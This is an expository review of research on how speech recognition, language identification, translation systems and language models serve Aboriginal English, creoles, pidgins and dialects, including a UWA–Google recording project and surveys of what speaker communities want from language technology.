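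Character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, can penalise a spelling variant as heavily as a confusion between two languages. Writing "Cadigal" for "Gadigal" gets one letter in seven wrong, an error of about 14%, which is a lighter penalty than a whole wrong word. Writing "Kukatj" for "Kukatja" receives the same 14%, although these are two unrelated Aboriginal languages whose homelands are thousands of kilometres apart. A list of accepted spellings can treat the first pair as the same name and keep the second pair separate. Compiling the list requires people who know the difference, so the team also plans to interview Aboriginal community members about how closely a transcript should match the reference.

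### Who set the goal

The University of Western Australia's *First Nations people to benefit from inclusive technology partnership* (2025) describes the project as led by the university's Language Lab. That seems accurate for the day-to-day work, but Google pays for the project and chose its technological goal, improving speech recognition for First Nations people. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that this kept Indigenous people from having full control and that the project did not come from the community.

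An Indigenous Advisory Committee meets online every three months. Its members include Clint Bracknell, a Nyungar academic, and Sharon Davis, an education leader from the Bardi and Kija peoples. The team approached Aboriginal scholars to join before it had secured funding, and early meetings dealt with how to record people and share the data safely. SBS reported that the committee would vet the recordings before Google received them, but Hutchinson and colleagues write that Collard's team screens the recordings and the committee gives critical feedback. The committee would have much more power if it could withhold recordings than if it could only comment on them.

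The university owns the recordings and decides who else may use them. Google gets a licence to use them commercially and will own any models it trains on them. Owning the recordings doesn't in itself give the university a say over those models. The university is also not an Indigenous organisation, although it has set up Indigenous governance for the data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, instead built speech recognition that it owns.

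The research agreement also has a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, in which the two sides accept that Australian protocols "may be relevant" and promise to work out together how far to apply them. The clause is better than none, but it obliges the two sides only to discuss the protocols.

Indigenous people have a good deal of influence over how the project works, from the pictures to the spelling, but much less over whether to build speech recognition or when it goes into products. They also get some benefits that don't depend on Google's success, since the project pays speakers and employs Indigenous researchers, who can use their experience elsewhere.

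### No published error rates

SBS reported that Google's services were due to support Aboriginal English in mid-2026, but warned that a shortage of reference material and cultural sensitivities could delay this. By early December 2026, no launch appeared to have been announced. The team had expected to make the recordings openly available if the advisory committee agreed, but it seems to have released neither the recordings nor final licence terms for other users.

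There also seem to be no published error rates for Aboriginal English or Kriol. Hutchinson's announcement mentions a "serious misalignment" between speech and captions in the YouTube videos but gives no figures. The public evidence that recognition works badly for Aboriginal English is therefore limited to speakers' accounts, that brief statement and research on other varieties. Together, these sources are convincing evidence of a problem, but they don't show how big it is or give outsiders a baseline for judging whether Google has reduced it.

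Even a published error rate would be hard to interpret without a comparison. The best current systems get about 2% of words wrong in read speech and 5–12% in spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026). An error rate of 10% for people chatting at home in Aboriginal English might be no worse than for other speakers. Google could test this by asking mainstream English speakers to describe the same pictures in similar rooms. It could also report the results for light and heavy Aboriginal English separately.

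*CamSpokenNLI* (2026) reports a similar test on contact varieties in Cameroon, though without a mainstream group recorded in the same way. The researchers played 114 recordings in Cameroon Pidgin English, and another 114 in Camfranglais, a mixture of French, English and local languages, to OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. They used three sizes of the model and three language settings, which produced 2,052 transcripts. They too found that the word error rate counts correct words in an unexpected spelling as errors, so they also measured errors by character. Some mistakes were more serious than spelling. Whisper misheard local words, sometimes produced text in a different script, and labelled 24 of the Camfranglais recordings as Haitian Creole.

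## Creoles and pidgins in translation systems and language models

*Findings of the First Shared Task for Creole Language Machine Translation* (Robinson, Bizon Monroc and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people who speak a creole at more than 180 million. Most creoles take the bulk of their vocabulary from English, French or another language with vast amounts of data. This resemblance causes problems as soon as developers start collecting text, even though one might expect it to help translation systems and chatbots handle creoles well.

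### Taken for French or English

When language identification software sorts web pages into training sets, it in effect combines how well each text fits a language with how common that language is:

score = P(text, given the language) × P(language)

In a worked example, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, assume that 40% of texts are in English and one in a million is in some rare language. A particular text fits the rare language a hundred times better than it fits English:

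- English: 0.0001 × 0.4 = 0.00004
- Rare language: 0.01 × 0.000001 = 0.00000001

English is still favoured by a factor of 4,000. A rare language with its own script or very different words can overcome this because its texts hardly fit English, but creoles lack such clear differences.

Developers can give rare languages extra weight, but then false matches outnumber correct ones. Suppose a crawl of 100 billion pages has 10,000 in the rare language. Software that finds 99% of them and wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the other pages returns 9,900 correct pages and about 10 million wrong ones.

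Louisiana Creole has a few thousand speakers and a lively revival movement on Facebook and Discord. None of the leading language identification systems includes it, so automatic translation often treats posts as French. Dent and colleagues gave Google Translate a sentence that means "I just made this example to show why it does not work". The software identified it as Bambara, a West African language, and translated "kofè" (why) as "coffee". Users can correct the language by hand, but only to one that Google supports.

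Dent and colleagues want the software to use context. If half the posts in a Louisiana Creole group are in the creole, the calculation above gives odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the creole. An earlier experiment suggests that narrowing the choice of languages helps. In *KréyoLID*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) mixed 200 Wikipedia articles in French Guianese Creole with 9,800 in French. GlotLID, which chooses among more than 1,600 varieties, found 91% of the creole articles. When the researchers limited it to three languages, it found all of them with no false alarms. However, Wikipedia is an easy test, and GlotLID had been trained partly on it.

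### Usable pages in the discard pile

*KréyoLID* also shows how much text the usual process loses. GlotCC, a recent collection of web text, contains only 49 pages in Réunion Creole, although the language has an active online community. The researchers searched FineWeb-2, a larger collection, including pages that its makers had labelled as a creole but rejected as poor quality. They accepted any page with at least five different words typical of the language.

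| Creole | Accepted from the kept pages | Accepted from the rejected pages |
|---|---|---|
| St Lucian and close relatives | 900 | 7,400 |
| Mauritian | 7,800 | 6,900 |
| Haitian | 222,800 | 351,000 |

Some of the recovered pages were in other languages, but most were in the right creole or a close relative. Even for Haitian Creole, the filter probably discarded more usable pages than it kept.

The same method works poorly for Nigerian Pidgin, which has few common words of its own. One list of supposedly typical Pidgin words consists largely of standard English words about crime and pop culture. Word pairs such as "no dey" did better in a preliminary test, because Pidgin often differs from English in how people combine words.

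### Stigma and spelling

Better filters can only find text that somebody has written. Lent, Tatariya and colleagues argue in *CreoleVal* (2024) that stigma keeps creoles out of government documents, schoolbooks and local news, even where nearly everyone speaks one. Some speakers have learned to regard their creole as broken English and may not think of it as a language at all. Researchers who pick languages by family also tend to leave creoles out, because a widely used database of the world's languages puts them in a family called "other".

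Religious organisations have made up for some of the shortage of training text. Merx, Thieberger and Vylomova (2026), in *The University of Melbourne WMT 2026 CreoleMT Submission*, trained a translation system for three English-based languages of the Pacific: Tok Pisin in Papua New Guinea, Bislama in Vanuatu and Pijin in Solomon Islands. At least 85% of the Tok Pisin sentences in the first round of training came from the Bible or Jehovah's Witnesses' publications.

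The Pijin text, mostly from the Witnesses' website, spells "first" and "change" as in English, while everyday Pijin has "fas" and "senis". When Merx and colleagues changed only the spelling of their training text, the system's score rose from 45.8 to 53.4, the biggest gain from any of their experiments. The score is chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a human translation. Like the word error rate, it penalises harmless spelling variants, such as "bilong" for "blong", so a Pijin speaker might notice much less improvement than the score suggests.

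### Help from related languages

When a language has little text, developers often train a model on related languages first, a method known as transfer. Lent (2022), in *NLP Across the Resource Landscape*, tested whether this works for creoles. She trained some models on a creole's ancestors, the languages that contributed to it, and others on unrelated languages as a control. She compared them by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). For Nigerian Pidgin, training on the ancestors did no better than training on unrelated languages. Training on related languages did help with non-creole languages, at least early in training.

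A creole can share much of its vocabulary with another language but have different grammar. Chavacano, in the Philippines, takes many words from Spanish but puts the verb first, as Tagalog does. Spelling can also obscure shared vocabulary. Haitian Creole "pwofesè" comes from French "professeur" (teacher), but a program that splits words into fragments finds few in common between them. Lent and colleagues cite a study in which Swedish was more useful than English or Portuguese for teaching software to identify parts of speech in Nigerian Pidgin.

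Combining a creole's training data with data from other creoles may work better. Merx and colleagues found that training on all three Pacific languages together raised the score by 1.8 points for Bislama and 1.4 for Pijin. Tok Pisin, which had far more data, gained 0.7, within their margin of error. These gains are small but require no new text. Results elsewhere are mixed. In the 2025 competition organised by Robinson and colleagues, one team trained a Seychellois Creole system on four related creoles, and its score barely changed.

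### What CreoleVal measured

When *CreoleVal* appeared in 2024, only 11 creoles had a dataset for testing any of the tasks it covers. It brought together tests of eight tasks in 28 creoles, including reading comprehension, translation and recognising names, though no creole had tests for more than six tasks. Among the older multilingual models that Lent and colleagues tested, two had been trained on one creole, Haitian Creole, and the others on none.

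A reading comprehension test used 30 children's stories and 120 multiple-choice questions, professionally translated into Haitian and Mauritian Creole. The team had money for more languages but couldn't find professional translators for them. The best model answered 52% of the Haitian questions and 49% of the Mauritian ones correctly, compared with 63% in English. Random guessing would score 25%.

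Models scored much higher where training data existed. Models trained on labelled examples identified parts of speech in Nigerian Pidgin with 98% accuracy, which suggests that the shortage of examples was a bigger obstacle than anything about Pidgin itself.

Translation scores depended heavily on the test. One English-to-Haitian system scored 59.2 on an existing collection of sentences but only 35.8 on stories from a Haitian educational website, measured by chrF, which compares only letters. Lent and colleagues trained another system mainly on Bibles and Jehovah's Witnesses' texts. It scored 43.9 on the same stories but tended to insert religious content that wasn't in the original.

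### Translation in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 competition, one team's Mauritian Creole system scored 57.7 when translating a standard set of general texts from English, compared with 49.1 for the existing system. On the organisers' own test, however, it scored 43.1 against 49.7. Participants also found that translation out of a creole usually worked better than translation into one, which helps outsiders read creole texts more than it helps creole speakers read texts in other languages.

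Some of the published scores were far too high. The existing system scored 92.0 when translating from English into Guinea-Bissau Creole, but it had been trained on some of the test sentences. After the organisers removed these, it scored 29.3. This drop probably exaggerates the problem, because the replacement test had only 23 sentences, some of which may have been unusually hard. It is still a good reason to distrust a very high score for a language with little text.

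In 2026 the Melbourne team tested its Pacific system on Bouquet, a varied set of everyday sentences, and on 300 transcribed sentences of real speech per language. The chrF++ scores for translation from English were:

| Language and test | Best existing open model tested | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Melbourne system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tok Pisin, Bouquet | 46.7 | 51.9 | 51.5 |
| Tok Pisin, speech | 37.8 | 41.0 | 47.7 |
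| Pijin, speech | 29.5 | not tested | 44.0 |
| Bislama, speech | 40.3 | not tested | 57.5 |

A university team working with a single graphics processor thus matched one of Google's models on everyday Tok Pisin and beat it on speech. The Melbourne system had an advantage on the speech test because it had trained on other transcripts from the same project. But even a little suitable data can help considerably, as adding only about 1,600 transcribed sentences raised the Pijin score by almost seven points. Merx and colleagues note that Google Translate covers Tok Pisin but not Pijin or Bislama, although Bislama is an official language of Vanuatu.

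### Which Pidgin do the models write?

In 2017 the BBC launched a Pidgin news site for readers across West Africa. Nigerian Pidgin, also called Naija, got its own Wikipedia in 2022. The two websites write differently:

- English: Two persons in the car were injured.
- BBC style: Two pesin in di car dey injured.
- Wikipedia: Na wund di two pesin get for di moto.

*Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models write Pidgin in the style of the Naija Wikipedia or the BBC. A bilingual speaker translated about 500 sentences from the Naija Wikipedia into English, and a professional translator then translated the English into BBC-style Pidgin. The researchers asked models to translate the same English sentences into Pidgin and compared the results with both Pidgin versions.

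| Text compared (chrF++) | With BBC style | With Wikipedia Naija |
|---|---|---|
| The English sentences, unchanged | 73.4 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 74.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 83.1 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, five examples | 80.3 | 53.1 |

Adelani and colleagues conclude that generative AI represents only the BBC variety. GPT-4o's 23-point advantage in BBC style is much weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the untranslated English sentences already match BBC style better by 22 points. The results with five examples are better evidence, since GPT-4o then beat the untranslated English by nearly ten points in BBC style but by only about three in Naija.

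The test may also exaggerate how close the BBC's Pidgin is to English, since the translator worked from English sentences. Genuine BBC articles scored 65.2 against their English translations, lower than 73.4 but still well above Naija's 51.3.

Individual translations show the same tendency. Without examples, GPT-4o wrote "give dem the money because", while the Wikipedia version has "giv dem di moni bikos". With five examples, it wrote "di moni becos", which is much closer. Most of the differences are in spelling, and Naija has no standard spelling. The low scores therefore partly reflect differences between the model's spelling and the conventions of a small group of Wikipedia editors.

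It is also uncertain whether those editors write Pidgin as people speak it. Adelani and colleagues interviewed two of the editors, both volunteers without formal training in linguistics. The two editors said they try to write as their community talks and prefer words from Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá that many Nigerians know. Transcripts of spoken Naija give this account some support. They share about 54% of their vocabulary with their English translations, compared with 52% for the Wikipedia sentences and 71% for the BBC articles. Wikipedia is therefore probably closer than the BBC to everyday speech, at least in vocabulary.

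According to Adelani and colleagues, the Nigerians who favour the BBC's variety of Pidgin are mostly educated and can read English anyway. A chatbot that writes like the BBC may therefore mainly suit people who have little need for Pidgin. However, the researchers did not ask ordinary speakers which version they found easier to read. In *An AI-Based Adaptive Learning Platform for Multilingual and Low-Resource Educational Contexts* (2026), 18 native speakers rated the Pidgin of a small model trained for teaching and generally found it understandable, but that survey is too small to show which style most people would prefer.

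### Understanding Pidgin

Models handle Pidgin better when they only have to understand it. GPT-4o scored 68.9 when translating Naija into English, far above the 51 or so for leaving it unchanged. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, put 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics to eight models, in English and four Nigerian languages. The percentages of correct answers include:

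| Model | English | Pidgin | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 19 |
| Average of all eight | 20 | 18 | 11 |

The models lost less than three points on average in Pidgin, although its Wikipedia is the smallest of the four. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the small drop to Pidgin's similarity to English. Lent's models in 2022 did not benefit in this way from ancestor languages, but they were far smaller and trained on far less text.

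Low scores have little room to fall, so this test may understate how much performance drops in Pidgin. The models did much better on questions about Britain and the United States, where the published gaps imply a loss of about five points. Most answers were a number or a name, so the test does not show whether a model can write a paragraph in Pidgin.

The more serious problem for Nigerian users is that no model answered more than 31% of the Nigerian questions correctly in any language. Someone who asked about Nigeria's fertility rate in Pidgin would usually get a wrong answer, but would probably get one in English too.

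In everyday conversation, the meaning of a sentence can depend on the situation as well as the words. *Wazobia Eval* (Okoye, 2026) tests whether models understand such meanings. For example, "You don try well well" congratulates someone who is the first in their family to graduate, but it is sarcastic when said to a mechanic who has damaged a customer's car. The test's pilot had only 16 items, too few to show how well models do.

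### Haitian Creole: official but still poorly served

Haitian Creole has much of what Nigerian Pidgin lacks. It is an official language of Haiti, has a standard spelling that differs clearly from French, and has more than 13 million speakers. Language identification software recognises it far more easily than it does other French-based creoles. Even CBP One supported it.

Haitian Creole is an official language, but not every language model handles it well. In *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, Clervilsson and Guo (2026) asked small and medium-sized open models for short stories. The models wrote coherent English, but most, including some whose developers list Haitian Creole as supported, could write no more than a few coherent sentences in it. Mistral's models did best, so the researchers used them for the main tests.

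In those tests the models filled gaps in sentences with Haitian names, such as those of foods, musicians and places. They often mixed French and Creole place names and misidentified Haitian festivals. Mistral's large model gave fewer suitable answers than its medium one, so a bigger model is not automatically a safer choice. The researchers counted only exact matches with their own lists, so some answers marked wrong may have been regional names or spellings that the lists lacked. This difficulty remains despite the official spelling, because existing Haitian datasets also spell words inconsistently.

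The study did not run the full set of tests on the leading closed chatbots, so they may do considerably better. But small open models matter for inclusion because organisations can run them cheaply or offline. A Haitian school that relied on one might get worse help than a school that could pay for a large commercial system.

### "They can use English or French"

A company might reasonably ask why it should support a creole for speakers who can use the official European language. Many educated Nigerians, for example, read English more easily than Pidgin, which few people have learned to read at school.

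But people in Nigeria learn English mostly at school, so those who had little schooling are the least able to fall back on it. Some people speak only a creole. Others know some English but may not know enough to follow medical instructions or dispute a bill. Creole speakers in an earlier survey said they wanted machine translation, which suggests that English or French does not always meet their needs.

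Robinson and colleagues cite Steven Bird's view that where communities use a creole to talk to one another, building technology for it may be more practical than starting with every local language. Nigeria, for example, has more than 500 languages. Adelani and colleagues estimate that about 120 million people speak Naija (Nigerian Pidgin) as a first or second language, nearly as many as the 132 million they give for Hausa, Yorùbá and Igbo combined. One good Naija system could therefore reach speakers of hundreds of languages that may not have systems of their own for years.

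The figure of 120 million Nigerian Pidgin speakers overstates the benefit, since it includes people who are just as comfortable in English. A better measure is the number of people who understand Pidgin well but English poorly, which a survey could estimate. Many of them may not read Pidgin, so a voice service would reach more of them than a written chatbot. Pidgin is most common in southern Nigeria, and in much of the north a service in Hausa would reach more people.

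## What speakers say they want: surveys of language communities

Since 2022, three research teams have asked speakers of creoles, German dialects and Indonesia's regional languages whether they want particular language technologies. The three groups gave quite different answers, partly because of who responded and how the researchers worded the questions.

### Who answered

For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (2022), Lent, Ogueji and colleagues talked to experts on several creoles and invited speakers on Twitter and Reddit to fill in a questionnaire. Thirty-seven people responded, 35 in English and two in French. The researchers asked which languages they used for texting, email and home assistants, and left plenty of room for explanations. They did not pay anyone, and wanted only respondents interested in the subject. They reported themes rather than percentages, and with so few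 respondents, the experts' opinions probably influenced the findings heavily.

*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages over three weeks in autumn 2023. The researchers recruited respondents through social media, mailing lists, acquaintances and dialect societies, and asked them to rate how useful each language technology would be for their dialect on a five-point scale. About a third of respondents were active in preserving their dialect, but excluding them hardly changed how the technologies ranked.

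The largest survey is Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*. The team received 861 responses in late 2024 and kept 811 after removing people who failed simple checks, such as adding one hundred to one hundred. Respondents spoke 70 of the country's more than 700 languages. The researchers spread the link through their professional networks, which included teachers, journalists and local language groups, and held a prize draw. They gave each tool an importance score:

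importance = (3 × "very important" + 2 × "important" + 1 × "not very important") ÷ (3 × all answers)

A tool that everyone considers very important scores 1, and one that everyone considers unimportant scores 0.

### Which tools they chose

| Tool | Creoles | German dialects (in favour) | Indonesia (importance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Wanted by some, as question answering | 43% | 0.86 |
| Translation | Wanted by many | 25–52%, depending on direction | 0.77 |
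| Spelling or grammar checker | Welcome in Haitian Creole, unwelcome in Nigerian Pidgin | 25% | 0.70 |
| Text to speech | Among the most wanted | 47% | 0.68 |
| Speech to text | Among the most wanted | 61% as Standard German, 58% as dialect | 0.68 |
| Voice assistant | Should understand creole accents | 71% if it understands dialect, 48% if it answers in dialect | 0.66 |

The columns use different scales, so only the rankings are comparable. Search ranked first in Indonesia but near the bottom among German dialect speakers, some of whom said they found it easier to type in Standard German. Assistants ranked last in Indonesia and first in the German survey.

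The Indonesian ranking is less reliable than it looks because the questions differed between tools. The researchers asked how important dictation, checkers and assistants were "for your needs", but how important search was for regional languages in general. A respondent may think Javanese should have a search engine without intending to use it.

They also scored translation differently. Respondents ticked the translation directions they considered important, and ticking one or two counted as answering "important". Nobody could answer "not very important", so a lukewarm respondent who ticked one box gave translation two points out of three, but might have given dictation only one. Someone who badly needed a single direction could not give translation all three points.

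Al Kautsar and colleagues conclude that Indonesians most want help with language barriers. That is plausible, but many respondents may have been thinking of other people's regional languages. Everyone filled in the form in Indonesian, so they could already read the national language. Almost 88% agreed that they often meet people whose regional language they can't understand. The most popular direction for translation was from regional languages into Indonesian, which 72% ticked, compared with 53% for the reverse.

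Enthusiasm for AI was high, at 92.6%, while 36.3% of respondents had concerns about it. Among people who believed that current AI has privacy problems, 44.9% were concerned, compared with 26.9% of those who believed it has none. People who were aware of bias were also more likely to be concerned, but the difference was smaller. Some respondents were worried about privacy and bias, but those who believed that AI has privacy problems still wanted the tools almost as much as everyone else.

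Only 11% of respondents objected to researchers using their public posts to develop tools for regional languages. But the question opened with a statement that such tools require a lot of data, which may have encouraged people to agree. Individual answers also can't establish whether a community consents, which is the concern behind Indigenous data sovereignty.

### Communities that look alike

Lent and colleagues found that demand for language tools varied among creole communities, depending largely on how well people knew the local prestige language, such as English or French. Few Haitians speak French, and demand for tools in Haitian Creole was strong. Nearly all speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin are fluent in English, and both they and the experts had trouble thinking of a use for Pidgin tools.

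It also mattered whether people use the creole to communicate across language groups and how far society accepts it. Papiamento, in the Dutch Caribbean, and Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, are both used in multilingual societies where most people also speak a prestige language. Papiamento has official recognition in Aruba, while Singapore's government has campaigned against Singlish. Lent and colleagues expect Papiamento speakers to welcome a wide range of tools and Singlish speakers to be more interested in informal ones, such as chat.

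Preferences can vary even within one language. In Indonesia, speakers of the Pandhalungan dialect of Javanese were keener on digital assistants than speakers of two other Javanese dialects, and less keen on translation. These results come from small subgroups of an online sample, so they are a poor basis for deciding what to build, but they are a reason to ask each community what it wants.

### Spelling

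Almost two-thirds of the German dialect speakers opposed a standard spelling for their dialect, and 59% opposed spelling and grammar checkers. Several said that they wanted their writing to reflect exactly how people speak where they live. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour):

| Respondents | Standard spelling | Spelling or grammar checker |
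|---|---|---|
| Low German speakers | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Other dialect speakers in Germany and Austria | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Swiss German speakers | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Low German, spoken in northern Germany and the eastern Netherlands, is officially recognised as a language and has several proposed spelling systems. About 70% of its speakers in the survey were activists, compared with about 30% of the other Germans and Austrians. This difference explains only a little of the 1.6-point gap between the two groups' average ratings of checkers. Activists overall rated checkers about 0.8 points higher than non-activists, so 40 percentage points more activists would raise the average by about 0.3 points.

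The Swiss result is more surprising because Swiss respondents want a spellchecker least, even though about nine in ten write in their dialect, more than in either of the other groups. They write without a standard spelling and evidently don't miss one. Lent and colleagues found similar reluctance among Nigerian Pidgin speakers, who said a spellchecker would constrain them, while most Haitian Creole speakers, whose language has an official spelling, would welcome one.

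In the German survey, people who wanted a standard spelling were also somewhat more favourable to tools that write or speak in dialect. A developer should therefore find out what a community thinks about spelling before offering it a written tool. Where people disagree, a spellchecker could accept several spellings and flag only words that match none of them. Stopping existing software from interfering would be an even simpler improvement. Creole speakers complained that autocorrect set to English or French keeps changing their words.

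### Understanding a dialect or answering in it

German dialect speakers surveyed by Blaschke and colleagues mostly preferred tools that understand dialect to tools that produce it. For chatbots, 52% wanted one that could understand dialect and 34% wanted one that wrote it. The gap was larger for voice assistants, at 23 percentage points. Some speakers worried that the output would not match their own dialect. Blaschke and colleagues say the least popular kind of translation was from dialect into a foreign language, with 25% in favour. However, their average scores are lower for translation from a foreign language into dialect, which would fit the general pattern better.

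Hawaiian Pidgin speakers similarly wanted navigation apps to understand their accent and pronounce local street names properly. Better English software could do both without a separate Pidgin system.

Poor quality only partly explains this reluctance, since people may not want a machine to use their variety in a work email even if it writes it well. For *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans when a language model should write African American English. Most preferred mainstream English or a setting that let them choose. They favoured mainstream English for email and were more open to automatic adaptation in text messages. In a separate test, 228 Black Americans judged the models' African American English to be as authentic as transcripts of real speech and did not find it mocking.

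A chatbot that answers in dialect may need to use it sparingly. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of six varieties of English compared pairs of replies, one with as much dialect as an ordinary user might use and one with less. They preferred the reply with less dialect in 53% of the Indian English pairs and 99% of the Irish English pairs. Some thought the reply with more dialect was too colloquial for an assistant, although its features sounded natural coming from a person.

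People trying to revive a language have more reason to want technology that produces text or speech in it. Low German speakers rated chatbots that write Low German as highly as chatbots that understand it. Louisiana Creole speakers and experts saw translation into the creole as a way to give learners more to read. A sensible starting point is therefore to build tools that understand as many forms of a language as possible and let users choose the form of the answer.

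### Bird's argument

In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (2022), Steven Bird criticises many projects for assuming that every language lies on a scale from poor to rich in data and needs help to move up it. Small, mainly oral languages connect people with their families, land and ancestors. Vehicular languages, including creoles and regional forms of English, connect them with outsiders. Standardised languages serve schools, governments and global media. Giving all of them translation, dictation and a chatbot ignores these different uses.

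Software can translate a tsunami warning from French into English, and people who know both English and a contact variety can pass it on in that variety. Others then explain it in the local languages. Someone reporting an emergency to outsiders will often use a contact language, so poor support for that language is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a system in the local language. Bird therefore considers speech and translation tools for contact languages promising.

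He also describes a case where translation alone would have done little good because the advice itself was bad. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Australian authorities told Yolŋu people in Arnhem Land to stand apart from each other, although many lived in overcrowded houses. "Stay in your family groups" would have made more sense. Elders also objected that the authorities had bypassed them by choosing one person to spread the message.

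An obvious objection to this division of labour is that it can exclude people. Platzgummer and colleagues argue that systems that fail on non-standard varieties deny speakers of those varieties full access to digital spaces. A person who speaks only a local language would depend on a bilingual neighbour to deal with a bank or a clinic, and might not want the neighbour to know about a debt or an illness. The roles of languages also change, and developers who build tools only for a language's current uses may help to keep it out of offices and schools. Bird allows for some of this, since he does not want to confine any language to one role and accepts that communities may develop a local language for wider use.

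The surveys support Bird's objection to a standard package. Hawaiian Pidgin speakers saw little need for tools, Nigerian Pidgin speakers didn't want a spellchecker, and the Swiss were far more interested in an assistant that understood them than in a checker. Bird also quotes a report from Canada that the Indigenous communities one team had spoken with, apart from the Inuit, showed little interest in translation between their ancestral languages and English or French. They preferred tools for learning and using their languages. Participants at the 2014 Alice Springs workshop made similar requests.

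The Indonesian results are harder for Bird to explain. The 196 speakers of threatened languages rated every tool higher than the average respondent did, by 4% for search and translation and 9% for digital assistants. They seem to want much of the package that Bird warns against. Only the 17 speakers of moribund languages, which are close to extinction, were less interested in most tools, rating grammar checkers 35% below the average. An official told the researchers that the Beilel community had turned down government help to revive its language. The remaining speakers, five pairs of siblings, barely understand it and mostly use other languages, such as Kabola.

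But none of the surveys reached the people who matter most to this dispute, those who speak only a creole or a regional language, because the forms were in English, French or Indonesian. *Kreyòl-MT* (2024), a creole translation project, identifies monolingual speakers as the main beneficiaries and adds that many have limited literacy and might need speech translation. Bird is right that a small language doesn't automatically need every tool, but before a government relies on bilingual neighbours, it should find out how many people have no other way to use its services.

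### When a tool fixes one form as correct

Platzgummer and colleagues describe a project on the German dialects of South Tyrol that shows how a system can handle a non-standard form without imposing a standard on it. The project retrained the speech recogniser Whisper on local recordings and cut its word error rate from 56% to 12%. The system turns dialect speech into written Standard German, which an archive can search or translate. Because the output is scored against Standard German, some of the improvement may come from better replacement of dialect words with standard ones, as well as from better speech recognition.

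This suits the 61% of German dialect speakers surveyed who wanted transcripts in Standard German. It also leaves South Tyroleans free to spell dialect as they like in their messages, because the software never shows them a "correct" dialect spelling. It does less for the 58% who wanted dialect transcripts, or for Platzgummer, a speaker and linguist who would like them for research. Nobody appears to have surveyed South Tyroleans separately. Most consider their Standard German good enough, so Platzgummer and colleagues see little immediate danger to the dialects and expect speakers to use Standard German with language technology.

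Kurdish is in a more precarious position. Over 40 million people across several countries speak its varieties, and states have banned or suppressed the language for long periods. Developers have about 200 hours of recorded speech each for Northern and Central Kurdish, and both Google and Microsoft translate them. Southern Kurdish has about ten hours, and neither company translates it.

A developer could save time by adapting Central Kurdish tools for Southern Kurdish speakers. Platzgummer and colleagues fear that some of these speakers would then shift towards Central Kurdish online, because it has official status in Iraq and uses the same script. Others might give up Kurdish online and use Persian or Arabic, which most speakers under 50 already know. In either case, people would use Southern Kurdish less. This is a forecast, and the paper gives no figures on what speakers have done so far.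 For someone who would otherwise have tools only in Persian, a Central Kurdish tool might still be an improvement.

The danger depends on what the tool does with the user's words. A tool that accepts Southern Kurdish and finds the right web page doesn't require anyone to change how they write, but one that suggests Central Kurdish words and underlines Southern ones as mistakes teaches users every day that their own form is wrong. Developers could train a model partly on Central Kurdish but have Southern Kurdish speakers check what it writes, and could label the output by variety. They should also test whether the model understands the variety, which takes more than asking it. When Platzgummer asked several AI models "Versteasch du mi?" (Do you understand me?) in her dialect, they answered yes, which is weak evidence that they understood it.

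### Saying and using

All three surveys recruited people online, and the Indonesian sample was unusually well educated. About 83% had a university degree, and only one of the 861 respondents had never been to school. People who care about their language were also more likely to hear about the surveys and answer them, which probably inflates the measured demand.

Lack of experience with a tool may lead people to rate it lower. Only 14% of the German dialect speakers knew of any tool that supported their dialect, so most were rating something they had never seen. Indonesians who had never used speech-to-text software in any language rated it 17% below the average, and those who had never used a digital assistant rated assistants 23% below. Trying a tool may make people value it, but people who expect to find it useless are also less likely to try it. In Africa, respondents to a questionnaire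 in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) described translation and other language tools as scarce or poor. People who have used only poor tools may reject a good one, or may want it more.

Stigma can also lower the demand that people express, since speakers who have learned to look down on their creole may hesitate to ask researchers for tools in it. *Kreyòl-MT* notes that some find the idea of translating a creole offensive because it draws attention to differences from European languages. Speakers may also have practical reasons for caution. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that models showed more bias when they were told that someone spoke a dialect than when they had only dialect text, so a user might reasonably prefer an assistant that doesn't know they speak one.

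What people do can differ from what they say they want. Blaschke and colleagues asked whether tools would be useful, but deliberately did not ask separately whether respondents would use each one, so people could support a tool for the sake of the dialect or their grandparents. Only 31% said that suitable technology would lead them to use their dialect more often.

In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) observed which languages 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba used with a chatbot. Each student had two five-minute conversations, first about university and then about local food and culture. The students most often spoke Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba) with family and friends, and the chatbot had instructions to reply in whichever language they used. English still dominated both conversations. Papiamentu and Spanish together made up 15% of messages in the first and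 24% in the second.

Lent and colleagues expected speakers of this same creole to welcome technology. Shyness doesn't seem to explain the result, since students said they were no less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person. But the chatbot opened every conversation in English, and all the students were used to studying in other languages. The chatbot also didn't always follow its instructions. When one student wrote in Papiamentu, it answered in Spanish, and the student replied in English, "Speak Papiamentu!"

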